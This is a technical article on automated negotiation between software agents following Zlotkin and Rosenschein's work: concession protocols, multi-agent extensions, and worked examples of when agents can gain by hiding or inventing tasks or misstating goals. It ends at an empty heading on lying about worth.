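Zlotkin and Rosenschein found it somewhat surprising that a lottery over all the work is as good as any other deal. They pointed out that this holds only if time does not matter, since two postmen can finish sooner by dividing the letters. If both had to wait at the post office until the last letter was delivered, even the one with nothing to deliver might prefer to take a few.

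### Skipping to the end

Conceding step by step can also take a very long time. Wooldridge and colleagues note that the number of possible deals grows exponentially with the number of tasks, and the number of rounds can grow with it. The fax example, with three offices, takes five rounds. With 20 offices whose connection costs keep doubling, there are 1,048,576 ways to split the calls, and two agents that follow Zeuthen's rule need 524,289 rounds.

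If both agents know where the talks will end, they can agree on that deal immediately. In the one-step protocol, which Endriss credits to Rosenschein and Zlotkin, each agent makes a single proposal. The proposal with the higher product of the agents' utilities wins, and a coin toss settles ties. An agent's best strategy is to propose the deal that is best for itself among those with the highest product. In the fax example, agent 1 proposes (4, 3), agent 2 proposes (3, 4), and each has an expected utility of 3.5. If agent 1 proposed (5, 2) instead, the product would be only 10, so agent 2's proposal would win and agent 1 would get 3. For pure deals, the one-step protocol is both stable and efficient, a combination the longer protocol could not provide.

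It saves messages but does little to reduce the calculation. To find the best split of the faxes, an agent has to divide a list of costs into two groups with totals as close as possible, and no known method does this quickly for every long list. The calculation is harder for postmen, because even working out how far one must travel to deliver a single bag of letters requires finding the shortest route through a set of addresses, which is the travelling salesman problem.

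In the one-step protocol, someone must also compare the products, which requires knowing both agents' utilities. Endriss points out that in the longer protocol, an agent needs only its own utilities to check that the other has conceded. But it still needs to know the other's utilities to follow Zeuthen's rule.

By 1996 Zlotkin and Rosenschein no longer needed to choose between the two. They defined a product maximising mechanism as any protocol and strategy where the protocol treats both agents alike, the strategy is in equilibrium with itself, and agents that use it agree on a deal with the highest product of utilities. If several deals tie, the mechanism picks the one with the highest sum of utilities, choosing at random if those tie too. Their later results about lying apply to every such mechanism, so the weakness of the Zeuthen strategy in the last step does not affect them.

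### More than two agents

Some gains are impossible if only two agents can deal at a time. Endriss imagines three agents in a circle, each holding its second-favourite of three items. Each agent's favourite belongs to the neighbour on its left and its least favourite to the neighbour on its right. If any two swap, one of them gets its least favourite, so it will refuse. If all three pass their items to the right at the same time, each gets its favourite.

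A larger group reaches agreement when one agent makes a proposal that every other agent finds at least as good as its own. Concession is harder to define. When two agents consider only deals that neither can improve on without the other losing, asking for less is the same as offering the other more. With three agents, an agent can offer more to one opponent and less to another. Endriss identifies seven reasonable definitions of concession and tests whether each guarantees that the talks will end, and whether some agent can always concede until they reach agreement.

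| Type of concession | What the new proposal must do | Talks always end? | Someone can always concede? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Be better for every other agent | Yes | No |
| Weak | Be better for at least one other agent | No | Yes |
| Pareto | Be better for at least one other agent and worse for none of the others | Yes | No |
| Utilitarian | Raise the sum of the others' utilities | Yes | Yes |
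| Egalitarian | Raise the lowest utility among the others | Yes | No |
| Nash | Raise the product of the others' utilities | Yes | Only if every deal except the conflict deal is worth more than 0 to everyone |
| Egocentric | Be worse for the agent that proposes it | Yes | Yes |

With weak concessions, an agent can alternate forever between a proposal that pleases one opponent and a proposal that pleases another. Strong concessions can be impossible to make, even for an agent that is willing to give up. Suppose three agents each demand an indivisible prize. If one offers it to another, the third still gets nothing, so the offer is not a strong concession. It is not an egalitarian or a Nash concession either, because the lowest utility among the other two and the product of their utilities both stay at 0.

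The utilitarian and egocentric definitions pass both tests, but other agents cannot check whether a proposal meets them. No agent can tell from its own utility whether the sum of several utilities has gone up, or whether a proposal hurts the agent that made it. Of the seven definitions, only strong concessions let the other agents detect every violation without telling each other how the proposal affects them. No definition in Endriss's list ensures that talks end and never get stuck while also being easy to police.

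Zeuthen's rule is also hard to extend to more than two agents. One natural extension measures each agent's risk against the worst of the other proposals and requires the agent with the lowest risk to concede. Endriss gives an example in which that agent has no useful concession to make. Another extension requires a concession from the agent whose proposal has the lowest product of utilities, but a group can then accept a proposal with a product of 45 when two other current proposals have products of 80. Endriss considers that case somewhat unrealistic, because two of the agents did not start with their favourite deals.

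The one-step protocol extends to more than two agents without these difficulties. Every agent makes one proposal, and the group picks at random among the proposals with the highest product of utilities. Endriss studied the longer protocol anyway because it is closer to how people negotiate.

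## When it pays to lie about one's tasks

So far, each postman has known which letters the other is carrying. In 1989, Zlotkin and Rosenschein added an opening round for postmen who don't know this, the "−1 phase", in which both agents announce their tasks simultaneously. They then negotiate as if both lists were true. This is simple and adds little overhead, but it lets an agent improve its share by announcing a false list.

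### Three kinds of lie

An agent can lie about its tasks in three ways:

- It can hide a task that it has to do.
- It can announce a phantom task, which does not exist and which it could not produce if the other agent asked for it.
- It can announce a decoy task, which does not exist either but which it could produce on demand. A postman can make a decoy letter by scribbling a note and addressing an envelope.

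The difference between a phantom and a decoy matters only when a deal gives the invented task to the other agent. That agent will ask for the letter, and a postman who announced a phantom, unlike one who announced a decoy, has no letter to hand over. Hiding a letter doesn't carry this risk, because the liar delivers it privately.

The 1989 paper's example of hiding takes place on a ring of eight streets, each one unit long, with the post office at one corner. Agent 2 has a letter for the corner directly opposite the post office. Agent 1 has a letter for the corner next to the post office and another for the corner three streets from the post office in the other direction. Alone, each would walk 8 units. If both are honest, they toss a coin to decide which of them walks the whole ring with all the letters, and each expects to save 4 units.

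Now agent 1 hides the letter for the nearby corner. It seems to need to walk only 6 units alone, so no individually rational deal can make it walk all 8. In the only deal left in the negotiation set, agent 2 delivers agent 1's other letter on the way round, since it has to go to the far corner anyway. Agent 2 saves nothing, while agent 1 walks 2 units to deliver the hidden letter and saves 6.

This lie doesn't help agent 1 under an all-or-nothing deal, in which a lottery decides which agent does everything. The odds are set so that the two agents' expected shares of the apparent saving are equal. Agent 1 then has a 3/8 chance of walking the ring, and otherwise still has to deliver the hidden letter. It expects to walk 4.25 units and save 3.75, a little less than if it had been honest.

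Zlotkin and Rosenschein concluded in 1989 that honesty is an equilibrium when agents negotiate over mixed deals and liars who are caught face an infinite penalty. Their theorem assumed that the agents always settle on the all-or-nothing deal, and they conjectured that it held without this assumption. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) showed that the assumption is necessary, because an agent can gain by hiding letters under other mixed deals.

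### Three kinds of cost

Whether an agent can gain by lying depends partly on how the costs of tasks combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of task oriented domain. As before, c(X) is the cost of doing the set of tasks X.

- In a subadditive domain, doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately: c(X ∪ Y) ≤ c(X) + c(Y).
- In a concave domain, extra tasks never add more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. If Y contains X, then c(Y ∪ Z) − c(Y) ≤ c(X ∪ Z) − c(X).
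- In a modular domain, only the overlap matters: c(X ∪ Y) = c(X) + c(Y) − c(X ∩ Y).

Every modular domain is concave, and every concave domain is subadditive. The second claim follows from the definition of concavity when X is the empty set, since adding Z to Y then raises the cost by no more than the cost of Z alone.

The fax domain is modular, since the cost of a set of faxes is the sum of the connection charges. The postmen domain is subadditive because a postman can always walk one route after the other, but this depends on the rule that postmen return to the post office. Zlotkin and Rosenschein also describe a delivery domain, in which agents take containers to warehouses and stop at the last one. If two warehouses are one unit from the distribution point in opposite directions, an agent travels 1 unit to reach either one alone but 3 units to visit both, because it has to come back past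 the start. With a return trip, the distances would be 2 units for either warehouse alone and 4 for both, so combining the jobs would add no distance.

The postmen domain is not concave in general, because a letter can add more distance to a larger set of letters than to a smaller set within it. In one city, the post office and six addresses lie on a ring of seven streets, in the order post office, b, c, d, e, f, g. A seventh address, h, is in the middle of a two-street shortcut from the post office to d. Every street is one unit long. A postman with letters for d, e, f and g walks 6 units, going out by the shortcut and back round the ring. This route passes h, so a letter for h adds nothing. A postman with letters for all six addresses on the ring walks 7 units without passing h, and a letter for h adds 2.

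This cannot happen in a city whose roads form a tree, meaning they contain no loops. There, an extra address lengthens the trip by twice its distance from the nearest point on the existing route, and adding other addresses to the route never increases that distance. The postmen domain is therefore concave on trees. It is modular on a star, where the post office is at the centre and each address has its own road.

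Two of the paper's other classifications are doubtful. Zlotkin and Rosenschein classify a city as modular if streets of equal length connect every pair of addresses. But delivering one letter in such a city takes 2 units of travel, and delivering two letters to different addresses takes 3, when modularity would require 4. They also call the database domain concave without giving a proof, and whether it is concave seems to depend on what counts as one operation. Suppose each operation filters records by a single condition. Finding the women who earn over $50,000 takes two operations, in either order. A further query for everyone who earns over $50,000 takes no extra operations, because the agent can filter by salary first. But if the agent also needs a list of all the women, the salary query takes one extra operation. The query adds more work to the larger set of queries than to the smaller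 one, so this version of the domain is not concave.

### Which lies can pay

Zlotkin and Rosenschein combined the three lies, the three classes and the three types of deal into a table of 27 entries. Yagodnick and Rosenschein reprinted it in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*. The version below has one correction. The original has a plain "no" for hidden tasks under all-or-nothing deals in every class, but that is wrong when the liar has more work than the other agent, as a later example shows.

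| Domain | Deals | Can hiding a task pay? | Can a phantom pay? | Can a decoy pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Only for the agent with more work | Only if unpunished | Yes |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Yes | Only if unpunished | Yes |
| Concave | Pure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concave | All-or-nothing | Only for the agent with more work | No | No |
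| Concave | Mixed | Yes | No | No |
| Modular | Pure | Yes | No | No |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Only for the agent with more work | No | No |
| Modular | Mixed | Yes | No | No |

"Yes" means that the lie pays in at least one encounter in at least one domain of that class. It doesn't indicate how often such encounters occur, and the liar may need to know the other agent's tasks to recognise one. "No" is a much stronger result because it covers every encounter, including those in which the liar knows everything.

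"Only if unpunished" stands for entries that Zlotkin and Rosenschein marked T/P, for truth with a penalty. When the agents draw lots for all the work, the honest agent may have to deliver the phantom letter and would then discover that it does not exist. A large enough penalty for lying therefore makes honesty the better choice.

The original table needed only four theorems and four examples, because many entries follow from others. A lie that benefits the liar in some modular domain also does so in some concave domain, since every modular domain is concave. If a phantom can benefit the liar under pure deals, so can a decoy, which works the same way and is harder to expose.

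### A phantom letter under pure deals

In this example, both postmen have letters for addresses a and b, which are on different roads from the post office. Address a is 2 units away and b is 1 unit away, so each postman would walk 6 units alone. If both are honest, one goes to a and saves 2, while the other goes to b and saves 4. Each is equally likely to get the shorter trip, so each expects to save 3.

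Agent 1 falsely claims to have another letter, for an address 3 units beyond b. Working alone, it would now seem to need 12 units. The trip to the new address and back is 8 units, which is longer than agent 2's original round, so agent 2 cannot rationally accept it. Since agent 1 would supposedly pass b on the way, it gets the letters for b and agent 2 goes to a. Agent 1 walks only to b and back, and saves 4 units instead of 3. Agent 2 cannot check whether agent 1 delivered the extra letter.

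The lie works only because there are few ways to divide the letters. Under an all-or-nothing deal, agent 1's large claimed workload would give it a 3/4 chance of making all the deliveries. Even if it skipped the imaginary address, it would expect to walk 4.5 units and save only 1.5. The other quarter of the time, agent 2 would make all the deliveries and ask for the phantom letter.

### A decoy under all-or-nothing deals

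In the ring with the shortcut, an agent can gain by inventing a letter even when the agents draw lots. Agent 1 has letters for d, e, f and g, and agent 2 has letters for b and c. Agent 1 adds a decoy for h, which is already on its route.

| | Both honest | Agent 1 adds a decoy for h |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's declared cost alone | 6 | 6 |
| Agent 2's cost alone | 4 | 4 |
| Declared cost of all the letters | 7 | 9 |
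| Agent 1's chance of delivering everything | 9/14 | 11/18 |
| Agent 1's true utility | 1.5 | 1.72 |
| Agent 2's true utility | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The decoy makes cooperation look less useful than it is, cutting the apparent saving from 3 to 1. The agents then choose a lottery that seems to give each of them 0.5. But if agent 1 loses the draw, it walks 7 units and ignores h. If agent 2 loses, agent 1 hands over a real envelope and agent 2 walks all 9 units. Agent 1 gains 0.22 and agent 2 loses 1, so most of agent 2's loss benefits neither agent.

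Zlotkin and Rosenschein prove that an agent can find a decoy like this without seeing the other agent's list, provided it knows that its own tasks cost more. The earlier formula for agent 1's chance of doing everything in an all-or-nothing deal can be rewritten as

p = 1/2 + (c(T₁) − c(T₂)) / 2c(T₁ ∪ T₂).

If agent 1 has more work, p is above one half. Agent 1 picks decoys on its own route, so its declared cost c(T₁) does not change. If the decoys increase the declared joint cost c(T₁ ∪ T₂), the fraction shrinks and p falls towards one half. If they also lie on the joint route, p stays the same. The decoys may therefore help the agent and never harm it. For the agent with less work, p starts below one half and the same trick would raise it.

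Subadditivity ensures that the declared joint cost never exceeds the sum of the two agents' separate costs, so the lie can make an agreement look worthless but not harmful. If the joint cost equals that sum, neither agent appears to save anything, and the liar has to rely on the other agent agreeing anyway.

This decoy is more of a threat than the phantom letter. To choose a useful phantom letter, agent 1 had to know which letters agent 2 was carrying. A company could program its agents in advance to use the default decoy whenever they had reason to think they had more work than the other side.

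### Hidden letters on a star

Hiding a task can benefit an agent even in modular domains. Suppose two agents each have letters for the same two addresses on a star, at distances 1 and 2 from the center. Under pure deals, each agent expects to save 3 if both are honest. If agent 1 hides its letter for the nearer address, the deal with the highest product of apparent savings sends agent 1 to that address and agent 2 to the farther one. Agent 1 delivers its hidden letter on the same trip and saves 4.

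The corresponding example for mixed deals has six addresses, each one unit from the post office, so a round trip to each is 2 units. Agent 1 has letters for a, c, d, e and f, and agent 2 has letters for a, b, c, d and e. Each agent would walk 10 units alone. Together they need to walk 12, which saves 8, or 4 for each agent.

Agent 1 hides its letter for a. Its declared cost falls to 8, but the joint cost stays at 12 because agent 2 also has a letter for a. The agents now seem to save 6 between them, so each should appear to save 3. One mixed deal that achieves this divides the addresses into {a, f} and {b, c, d, e}, with agent 1 taking the first set with probability 3/4 and the second otherwise.

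With the short list, agent 1 goes to a for agent 2 and delivers its own hidden letter there without walking any farther. With the long list, it has to make an extra trip to a. Its expected walk is 3/4 × 4 + 1/4 × 10 = 5.5 units, so it saves 4.5 units instead of 4.

The all-or-nothing deal also makes each agent appear to save 3, but agent 1 then does everything with probability 5/12 and makes a separate trip to a with probability 7/12. It expects to walk 6 1/6 units and save 3 5/6, less than it would have saved by telling the truth.

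Whether the lie pays therefore depends on which deal the mechanism picks. Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that agent 1 still expects to save more than 4 by lying if the mechanism sometimes picks the all-or-nothing deal. But another 20 mixed deals have the same apparent savings, and in many of them agent 1 usually gets a list without *a*. Since the mechanism picks among all 22 with equal probability, agent 1 saves 3 5/6 on average, and the lie does not pay. The table's entry is still right, but proving it requires a different encounter.

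### When hiding pays under all-or-nothing deals

Under an all-or-nothing deal, an agent that hides a task appears to have less work, so it is less likely to have to do all the declared tasks. But if the other agent does them, the liar still has to do the hidden task itself. Zlotkin and Rosenschein state that this lie never benefits the liar in a subadditive domain.

The proof compares expected costs. The two agents' true costs are a and b, and their joint cost is c. Agent 1 hides tasks that would cost l to do alone, which changes its declared cost to a* and the declared joint cost to c*. If agent 1 is honest, its expected cost is (c + a − b)/2. If it lies, it does everything with probability p*, found by putting the declared figures into the same formula as before, and its expected cost is p*c + (1 − p*)l. Subadditivity limits how much the lie can change the declared figures, since a ≤ a*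 + l and c ≤ c* + l. These two inequalities imply that agent 1's expected cost is at least as high when it lies as when it is honest, provided that a ≤ b.

The published proof leaves out this last condition. Near the end, it replaces c* + l, which is multiplied by b − a, with the smaller number c. That step is valid only if b − a is zero or positive, so it fails when the liar has more work than the other agent.

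The theorem also fails in this case. Suppose a star has four addresses that each cost 2 to visit, and agent 1 has letters for all four while agent 2 has letters for two of them. Their separate costs are 8 and 4, and the joint cost is 8. If both are honest, agent 1 does the whole round with probability 3/4, and each agent saves 2 on average.

If agent 1 hides its letter for one of the shared addresses, its declared cost falls to 6 while the joint cost stays at 8, so its chance of doing the round falls to 5/8. It expects to walk 5/8 × 8 + 3/8 × 2 = 5.75 units, which saves it 2.25 instead of 2. Agent 2's saving falls from 2 to 1. Hiding the letter helps agent 1 here because it is more likely than not to do the round, and the round passes the hidden letter's address anyway.

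A star is modular, so all-or-nothing deals do not fully protect any of the three classes against hiding. A star is also a tree, so the example contradicts the claim in *The case of the lying postman* that no combination of lies is beneficial on trees under these deals. The example also provides the missing support for the mixed-deal entry, since agent 1 saves 2.25 on average if the mechanism picks uniformly at random from all the tied mixed deals.

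The liar also needs little information to do this. In a modular domain, hiding a task that the other agent does not share leaves the liar's savings unchanged. An agent therefore has little to lose by hiding a task if its declared workload would still be the larger of the two.

### Why invented tasks fail in concave domains

The theorem about decoys in concave domains is sound, and it covers all mixed deals, including all-or-nothing ones. The argument has three steps:

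1. Agent 1's own tasks are part of the joint set, so by concavity the decoys add at least as much to its declared cost as to the joint cost. The apparent saving, a* + b − c*, is therefore at least as large as the true one, a + b − c.
2. Agent 2 gets half of the apparent saving. This half is real, because agent 2's share of the cost already includes any decoys it may have to deliver. Agent 2 is thus at least as well off as if agent 1 had been honest.
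3. The lie cannot reduce the cost of the real tasks, so the two agents' true savings still add up to at most a + b − c. If agent 2 gets at least half of this, agent 1 gets at most half, which is what it would have had by telling the truth.

Phantom tasks fail for the same reason and may also be discovered. On the ring with the shortcut, the argument fails at the first step, because the decoy for h added 2 to the joint cost but nothing to agent 1's declared cost.

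In 1993 Zlotkin and Rosenschein announced a broader result, that no lie can benefit an agent in a concave domain with all-or-nothing deals. For hidden tasks, however, the proof in the 1996 article shows only that lying does not increase the agent's apparent saving. The true saving can be larger, because the agent still has to get the hidden task done and the deal may accomplish this without extra work. In the four-address star, the liar appears to save 1 but actually saves 2.25. Designers can safely conclude that all-or-nothing deals in a concave domain remove the incentive to invent tasks, but the busier agent may still have a reason to hide some.

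### Known costs, penalties and larger groups

All of these results assume that the agents share a cost function and both know it. A postman can lie about which letters he has to deliver, but not about how hard it is for him to walk. Real delivery firms have different wages and vehicles, so they would have to report their own costs and could lie about those too. A forum post, *Lying in negotiations*, considers bargainers who can misstate their utilities and finds no principled way to get rid of liars, though it suggests that a false report is harder to construct if it has to work against many partners at once.

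Under a mechanism that did not maximise the product of declared utilities, an agent might gain from different lies.

Someone has to impose the penalties. The 1989 paper assumed an infinite penalty, so that even a tiny chance of discovery would deter a liar. If the penalty is finite, deterring a lie that gains 1 unit and has a 1 in 20 chance of discovery takes a fine of about 20 units. A fine that large would be hard on a postman who had accidentally lost a letter. The paper also assumed that lies are discovered only during the negotiation. If agents could watch one another's routes afterwards, hiding letters would be riskier than the table suggests.

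Agents can also lie about what they want the world to look like. *Incomplete Information and Deception in Multi-Agent Negotiation* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1991) shows this for agents that move blocks.

The original theorems cover two agents. Yagodnick and Rosenschein extended them to larger groups and found the same pattern of entries for all three types of deal. Their theorem about hiding includes groups of two, so the four-address star is a counterexample to it as well. They could not find an equally simple version of the default decoy. With several agents, an agent can no longer be sure that a decoy will do no harm just from knowing that its own costs are higher.

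In larger groups, some agents can also gain by excluding others, even when everyone is honest. In one of Yagodnick and Rosenschein's examples, three postmen deliver letters on a star-shaped graph. The first two have letters for the same two addresses and would each walk 8 units alone. The third has a letter for a different address and would walk 6. Together they can save 8 units, and a mechanism that maximises the product of utilities gives each of them 2 2/3, although the third postman contributes nothing to the saving. The first two would get 5 1/3 between them, but could save the full 8 by leaving the third out.

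## Agents whose goals conflict: blocks, worth and partial cooperation

Zlotkin and Rosenschein use the term "state oriented domain" for settings in which each agent wants the world to end up in one of a set of acceptable states, and some goals are incompatible. For example, when robots arrange blocks on a shared table, one robot may bury the block that another needs. A postman, by contrast, can deliver his own letters by travelling a known distance, whatever the other postmen do.

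### Side effects

Zlotkin and Rosenschein give the example of a married couple with one car. On a weekday, each would drive to work if the other were not there. To share the car, the husband can drop his wife at her office and drive on to his own, but he then drives farther than he would alone. At the weekend, the husband wants to do carpentry in the garage, where the car is parked, and the wife wants to drive to a baseball game. By taking the car, she clears the garage for him without being asked.

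Neither effect can occur among postmen, who help each other only by handing over letters.

A state oriented domain has four parts:

- a set S of all possible states of the world
- a list of agents
- a set J of joint plans, each of which moves the world from one state to another and gives every agent a role
- a cost function c, which gives the cost of each role

An encounter consists of a starting state s and a goal for each agent. Agent i's goal Gᵢ is the set of final states it would accept. The husband's weekday goal, for example, contains every state in which he is at work, wherever the car is. An agent achieves its goal either fully or not at all. The goal must also be a fixed set of states, so an agent cannot have the goal of thwarting the other agent whatever it wants. Each role has the same cost whichever agent plays it, so two agents can use a lottery to decide who does what, as the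 postmen did. Task oriented domains are a special case of state oriented ones.

### Three encounters with blocks

Most of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples use a table with numbered slots. A block stands in a slot or on another block, and an agent can hold one block at a time. Picking up a block costs 1, as does putting it down. In the three encounters below, a white block starts in slot 1 and a black block in slot 2. Slot 3 is empty, except in the compromise encounter, where it holds two gray blocks.

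| Encounter | Agent 1's goal | Agent 2's goal | Cost for each agent alone | Cost of achieving both goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | White alone in slot 2 | Black alone in slot 1 | 4 | 4 (2 each) |
| Compromise | White in slot 2, on any block | Black in slot 1, on any block | 2 | 8 (6 for one agent, 2 for the other) |
| Conflict | White on black in slot 2 | Black on white in slot 1 | 2 | Impossible |

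In the cooperative encounter, an agent working alone must first move the other block to slot 3. Two agents can lift both blocks at once and swap them, so each benefits from the other's presence.

In the compromise encounter, each agent working alone would put its block on top of the other's. To achieve both goals, the agents need the gray blocks as bases, so they have to move all four blocks. One agent lifts its block and holds it while the other moves the remaining three, and then the first puts its block down. Each agent would have preferred to work alone. An encounter can also be cooperative for one agent and a compromise for the other.

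### When saved cost is enough

The postmen measured utility by the cost a deal saved them. With this measure, two agents can agree on a plan that achieves both goals only if some joint plan meets two conditions. Write c₁ and c₂ for the agents' costs alone, and r₁ and r₂ for the costs of the two roles:

- Sum condition: c₁ + c₂ ≥ r₁ + r₂
- Min condition: the smaller of c₁ and c₂ is at least as large as the smaller of r₁ and r₂

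If the sum condition fails, at least one agent would do more work than it would alone. The min condition is also necessary because a lottery over roles cannot bring an agent's expected cost below that of the less costly role. If acting alone would cost the agents 1 and 10, and each role cost 4, the sum condition would hold, but the first agent would still refuse.

Together the conditions are also sufficient. Suppose agent 1 would have the lower cost acting alone, and it takes the lower-cost role. If agent 2 can accept the other role, they have a deal. If not, they can swap roles with just enough probability to raise agent 1's expected cost to its cost of acting alone. By the sum condition, agent 2's expected cost is then no more than its own cost of acting alone.

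The cooperative encounter meets both conditions, but the compromise encounter fails the sum condition because the agents would spend a total of 4 working alone and 8 working together.

### Worth

This makes saved cost a poor guide to what a sensible agent would accept. In another of Zlotkin and Rosenschein's examples, three agents want to use a communication line that can serve two at a time. Each could use it immediately if alone, but with all three present, one has to wait two time units. Measured by saved cost, waiting has a utility of −2, so every agent would refuse and the negotiation would fail, even though an agent with an important message would surely wait.

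Zlotkin and Rosenschein therefore replace the cost alone with the goal's worth, wᵢ, which is the highest expected cost that agent i would pay to achieve it. The utility of a deal that achieves the goal is then

utilityᵢ = wᵢ − expected costᵢ.

The two conditions still hold with w₁ and w₂ in place of c₁ and c₂.

Suppose that in the compromise encounter, agent 1's goal is worth 3 and agent 2's is worth 6. The total worth is 9 and the joint plan costs 8, which leaves 1 to share. Under the product rule, agent 1 takes the role that costs 2 with probability 7/8 and the role that costs 6 otherwise. Its expected cost is 2.5 and agent 2's is 5.5, so each has an expected utility of 1/2. Agent 2 has the higher expected cost only because its goal is worth more to it, so it has a reason to understate that worth.

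The deal also depends on Zlotkin and Rosenschein's strong assumption that if negotiation fails, the world stays in its starting state, where both agents have a utility of 0. But agent 2 could put its block on top of agent 1's at a cost of 2 and have a utility of 4, eight times what it gets from the deal. Unless something stops the agents from acting alone, each has a reason to move first instead of negotiating.

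### Tossing a coin over incompatible goals

In the conflict encounter, no final state satisfies both agents, however much they would pay. They can still toss a coin to decide which of them gets its goal. If agent 1 wins with probability p, the product of their utilities is

p(1 − p) × (w₁ − c₁) × (w₂ − c₂).

This is highest when p = 1/2, whatever the other numbers are. The agents therefore toss a fair coin even if one goal is worth far more than the other. The total utility would be higher if the agent with more to gain always won, but the other agent would then have no reason to agree.

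A fair coin will not satisfy an agent whose goal already holds at the start. That agent does best to let the talks fail.

Agents with incompatible goals can often do better than immediately tossing a coin to decide whose goal is achieved, because their plans may share a stage. Suppose each goal is worth 10 to its agent and would cost 6 to achieve alone. An immediate toss gives each agent an expected utility of ½ × (10 − 6) = 2. Now suppose the agents can complete the first stage together at a cost of 1 each, after which either could finish alone at a cost of 2. Tossing the coin after that stage gives each an expected utility of ½ × (10 − 2) − 1 = 3. The winner ends up with 7 and the loser with −1.

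Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a semi-cooperative deal and write it (t, J, q). The agents carry out the joint plan J to reach an intermediate state t, and then toss a coin that agent 1 wins with probability q. If qᵢ is agent i's chance of winning, its utility is

qᵢ × (wᵢ − cost of finishing from t) − cost of its role in J.

In their example, one agent wants a block moved one slot left and the other wants it moved one slot right, but both want a nearby stack of two blocks reversed. Each goal is worth 12 and costs 10 to achieve alone. If the agents toss a coin immediately, each has an expected utility of 1. If they reverse the stack together before the toss, that costs each agent 2, and moving the last block costs the winner another 2. The article gives the expected utility as 4, but this leaves out the loser's share of the work. By the formula above, it is ½ × (12 − 2) − 2 = 3.

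Cooperation can make a goal worth pursuing. If each goal were worth only 8, neither agent would spend 10 on it alone, but the semi-cooperative deal would still give each of them 1.

### Helping the winner

Agents can also cooperate after the coin toss. Suppose there are two stacks of blocks. Agent 1 wants only the first reversed, and agent 2 wants only the second reversed. Each goal is worth 10 units of work to its agent and takes 8 to achieve alone, so tossing a coin and leaving the winner to reverse its own stack gives each agent an expected gain of 1. The agents have no shared stage to complete before the toss.

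But two agents can reverse a stack for 2 each. If both promise to help whoever wins, the winner's utility is 8 and the loser's is −2, which averages 3. Each agent would have only 2 if it were alone with the blocks, so each benefits from the other's presence even though their goals have nothing in common.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a multi-plan deal. It consists of two joint plans, one for each agent's goal, and the odds of the coin that decides between them. It relies more on enforcement than a semi-cooperative deal does. Each agent works before the toss because it may win, but after the toss only a binding agreement makes the loser spend 2 on a goal that is worthless to it.

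### The Unified Negotiation Protocol

So far, the agents have needed to know what kind of encounter they were in before choosing a type of deal. The Unified Negotiation Protocol, which Zlotkin and Rosenschein introduced in *Negotiation and Conflict Resolution in Non-Cooperative Domains* (1990), removes this requirement. The name covers any product-maximising mechanism in which agents negotiate over semi-cooperative deals or the more general multi-plan deals.

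A semi-cooperative deal can describe every case. If the goals are compatible, the intermediate state can be one that satisfies both agents, and the coin toss makes no difference. If the agents cannot usefully share any work, the intermediate state is the starting state and they toss the coin at once. Zlotkin and Rosenschein adjust the utility formula so that an agent that loses the toss still counts the worth of its goal if the winner's final state also satisfies that goal.

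With these deals, the negotiation set is never empty as long as each goal is worth at least what it would cost the agent to achieve alone, because an immediate coin toss then leaves neither agent with a negative expected utility.

With the wider choice of deals, agents that could achieve both goals may prefer a gamble in which only one goal is achieved. Zlotkin and Rosenschein build an example from five copies of the compromise encounter and two stacks that both agents want reversed. Each agent's goal covers both stacks and the agent's own blocks in all five copies. Achieving it alone would cost the agent 26, which is also what the goal is worth.

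- To achieve both goals, each agent spends an average of 24 and gains 2.
- In the gamble, the agents reverse the two stacks together for 4 each and then toss a coin. The winner spends another 10 to finish its goal. Each agent expects ½ × (26 − 10) − 4 = 4.

The gamble does better because it avoids the large amount of work needed to make the two goals compatible. With these costs, the agents prefer it only if each goal is worth less than 30. But an owner who disliked risk might well choose the certain gain of 2 over an even chance of gaining 12 or losing 4.

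### Tidy agents

Some agents will accept any cost to achieve their goals, or cannot estimate what those goals are worth. They still prefer lower costs, but subtracting a cost from an unlimited worth does not give a usable utility.

For these agents, Zlotkin and Rosenschein propose a rule of cleaning up after yourself. A tidy agent offers to do enough of the joint plan that the other agent's part costs no more than achieving that other agent's goal alone would have. In the compromise encounter, the joint plan costs 8 and either agent could achieve its own goal alone at a cost of 2, so a tidy agent offers to do up to 6. If both agents are tidy, the product rule uses 6 as the worth of each goal and gives the agents equal chances of taking either role, so each has an expected cost of 4.

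Two tidy agents can always reach an agreement if some joint plan achieves both goals. The rule does not help when the goals contradict each other. Both designers also have to adopt it, because an agent that offered only 2 to a tidy opponent would get the easier role every time.

### Lying about goals

All these deals require the agents to know each other's goals and worths. Agents that lack this information can announce their goals and worths before negotiating, as the postmen announced their letters, but an agent may gain by announcing a false goal.

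Zlotkin and Rosenschein show this with a stricter version of the compromise encounter, in which each agent wants its block to rest on a gray block that stands on the table. Achieving either goal alone now costs 8, and the article sets each goal's worth at 8 too. The joint plan still costs 8 in total, with one role costing 6 and the other 2. If both agents are honest, they draw lots for the roles, and each has an expected utility of 4.

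Now agent 1 claims that any block will do as a base. It could achieve this easier goal alone with 2 units of work, so it cannot rationally accept more than that, and agent 2 has to take the role that requires 6. Because agent 2 still wants its own block on a gray one, the only final state that satisfies both its goal and agent 1's false goal also satisfies agent 1's real goal. Agent 1 therefore gets what it wanted for 2 units of work, and its utility is 6 instead of 4, while agent 2's utility falls to 2.

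A postman who hides a letter still has to deliver it. But in a state oriented domain, an agent that hides part of its goal can end up with less work, because the other agent may achieve that part as a side effect of its own work.

An agent can also gain by lying when the goals are incompatible. An immediate coin toss leaves little room for this, because the coin is fair whatever the agents say their goals are worth. But when the loser has to share the work, the odds depend on the declared worths. Suppose the two agents with separate stacks value their goals at 8 each, which is also the cost of achieving each goal alone. If both are honest, a multi-plan deal gives each of them 2. Agent 1 could pretend that it would also accept a different arrangement of blocks, which it could achieve alone at a cost of only 6. This lowers the apparent worth of its goal to 6, but the lowest-cost joint plan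 still achieves its real goal.

Under the product rule, the lie raises agent 1's chance of winning from 1/2 to 13/24 and its true utility from 2 to 2⅓. Zlotkin and Rosenschein put the chance at 4/7, which would also leave agent 1 better off than telling the truth, but that figure comes from equalising the declared utilities instead of maximising their product.

They found no incentive compatible mechanism for state oriented domains in which agents do not know each other's goals.

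### Lying about worth

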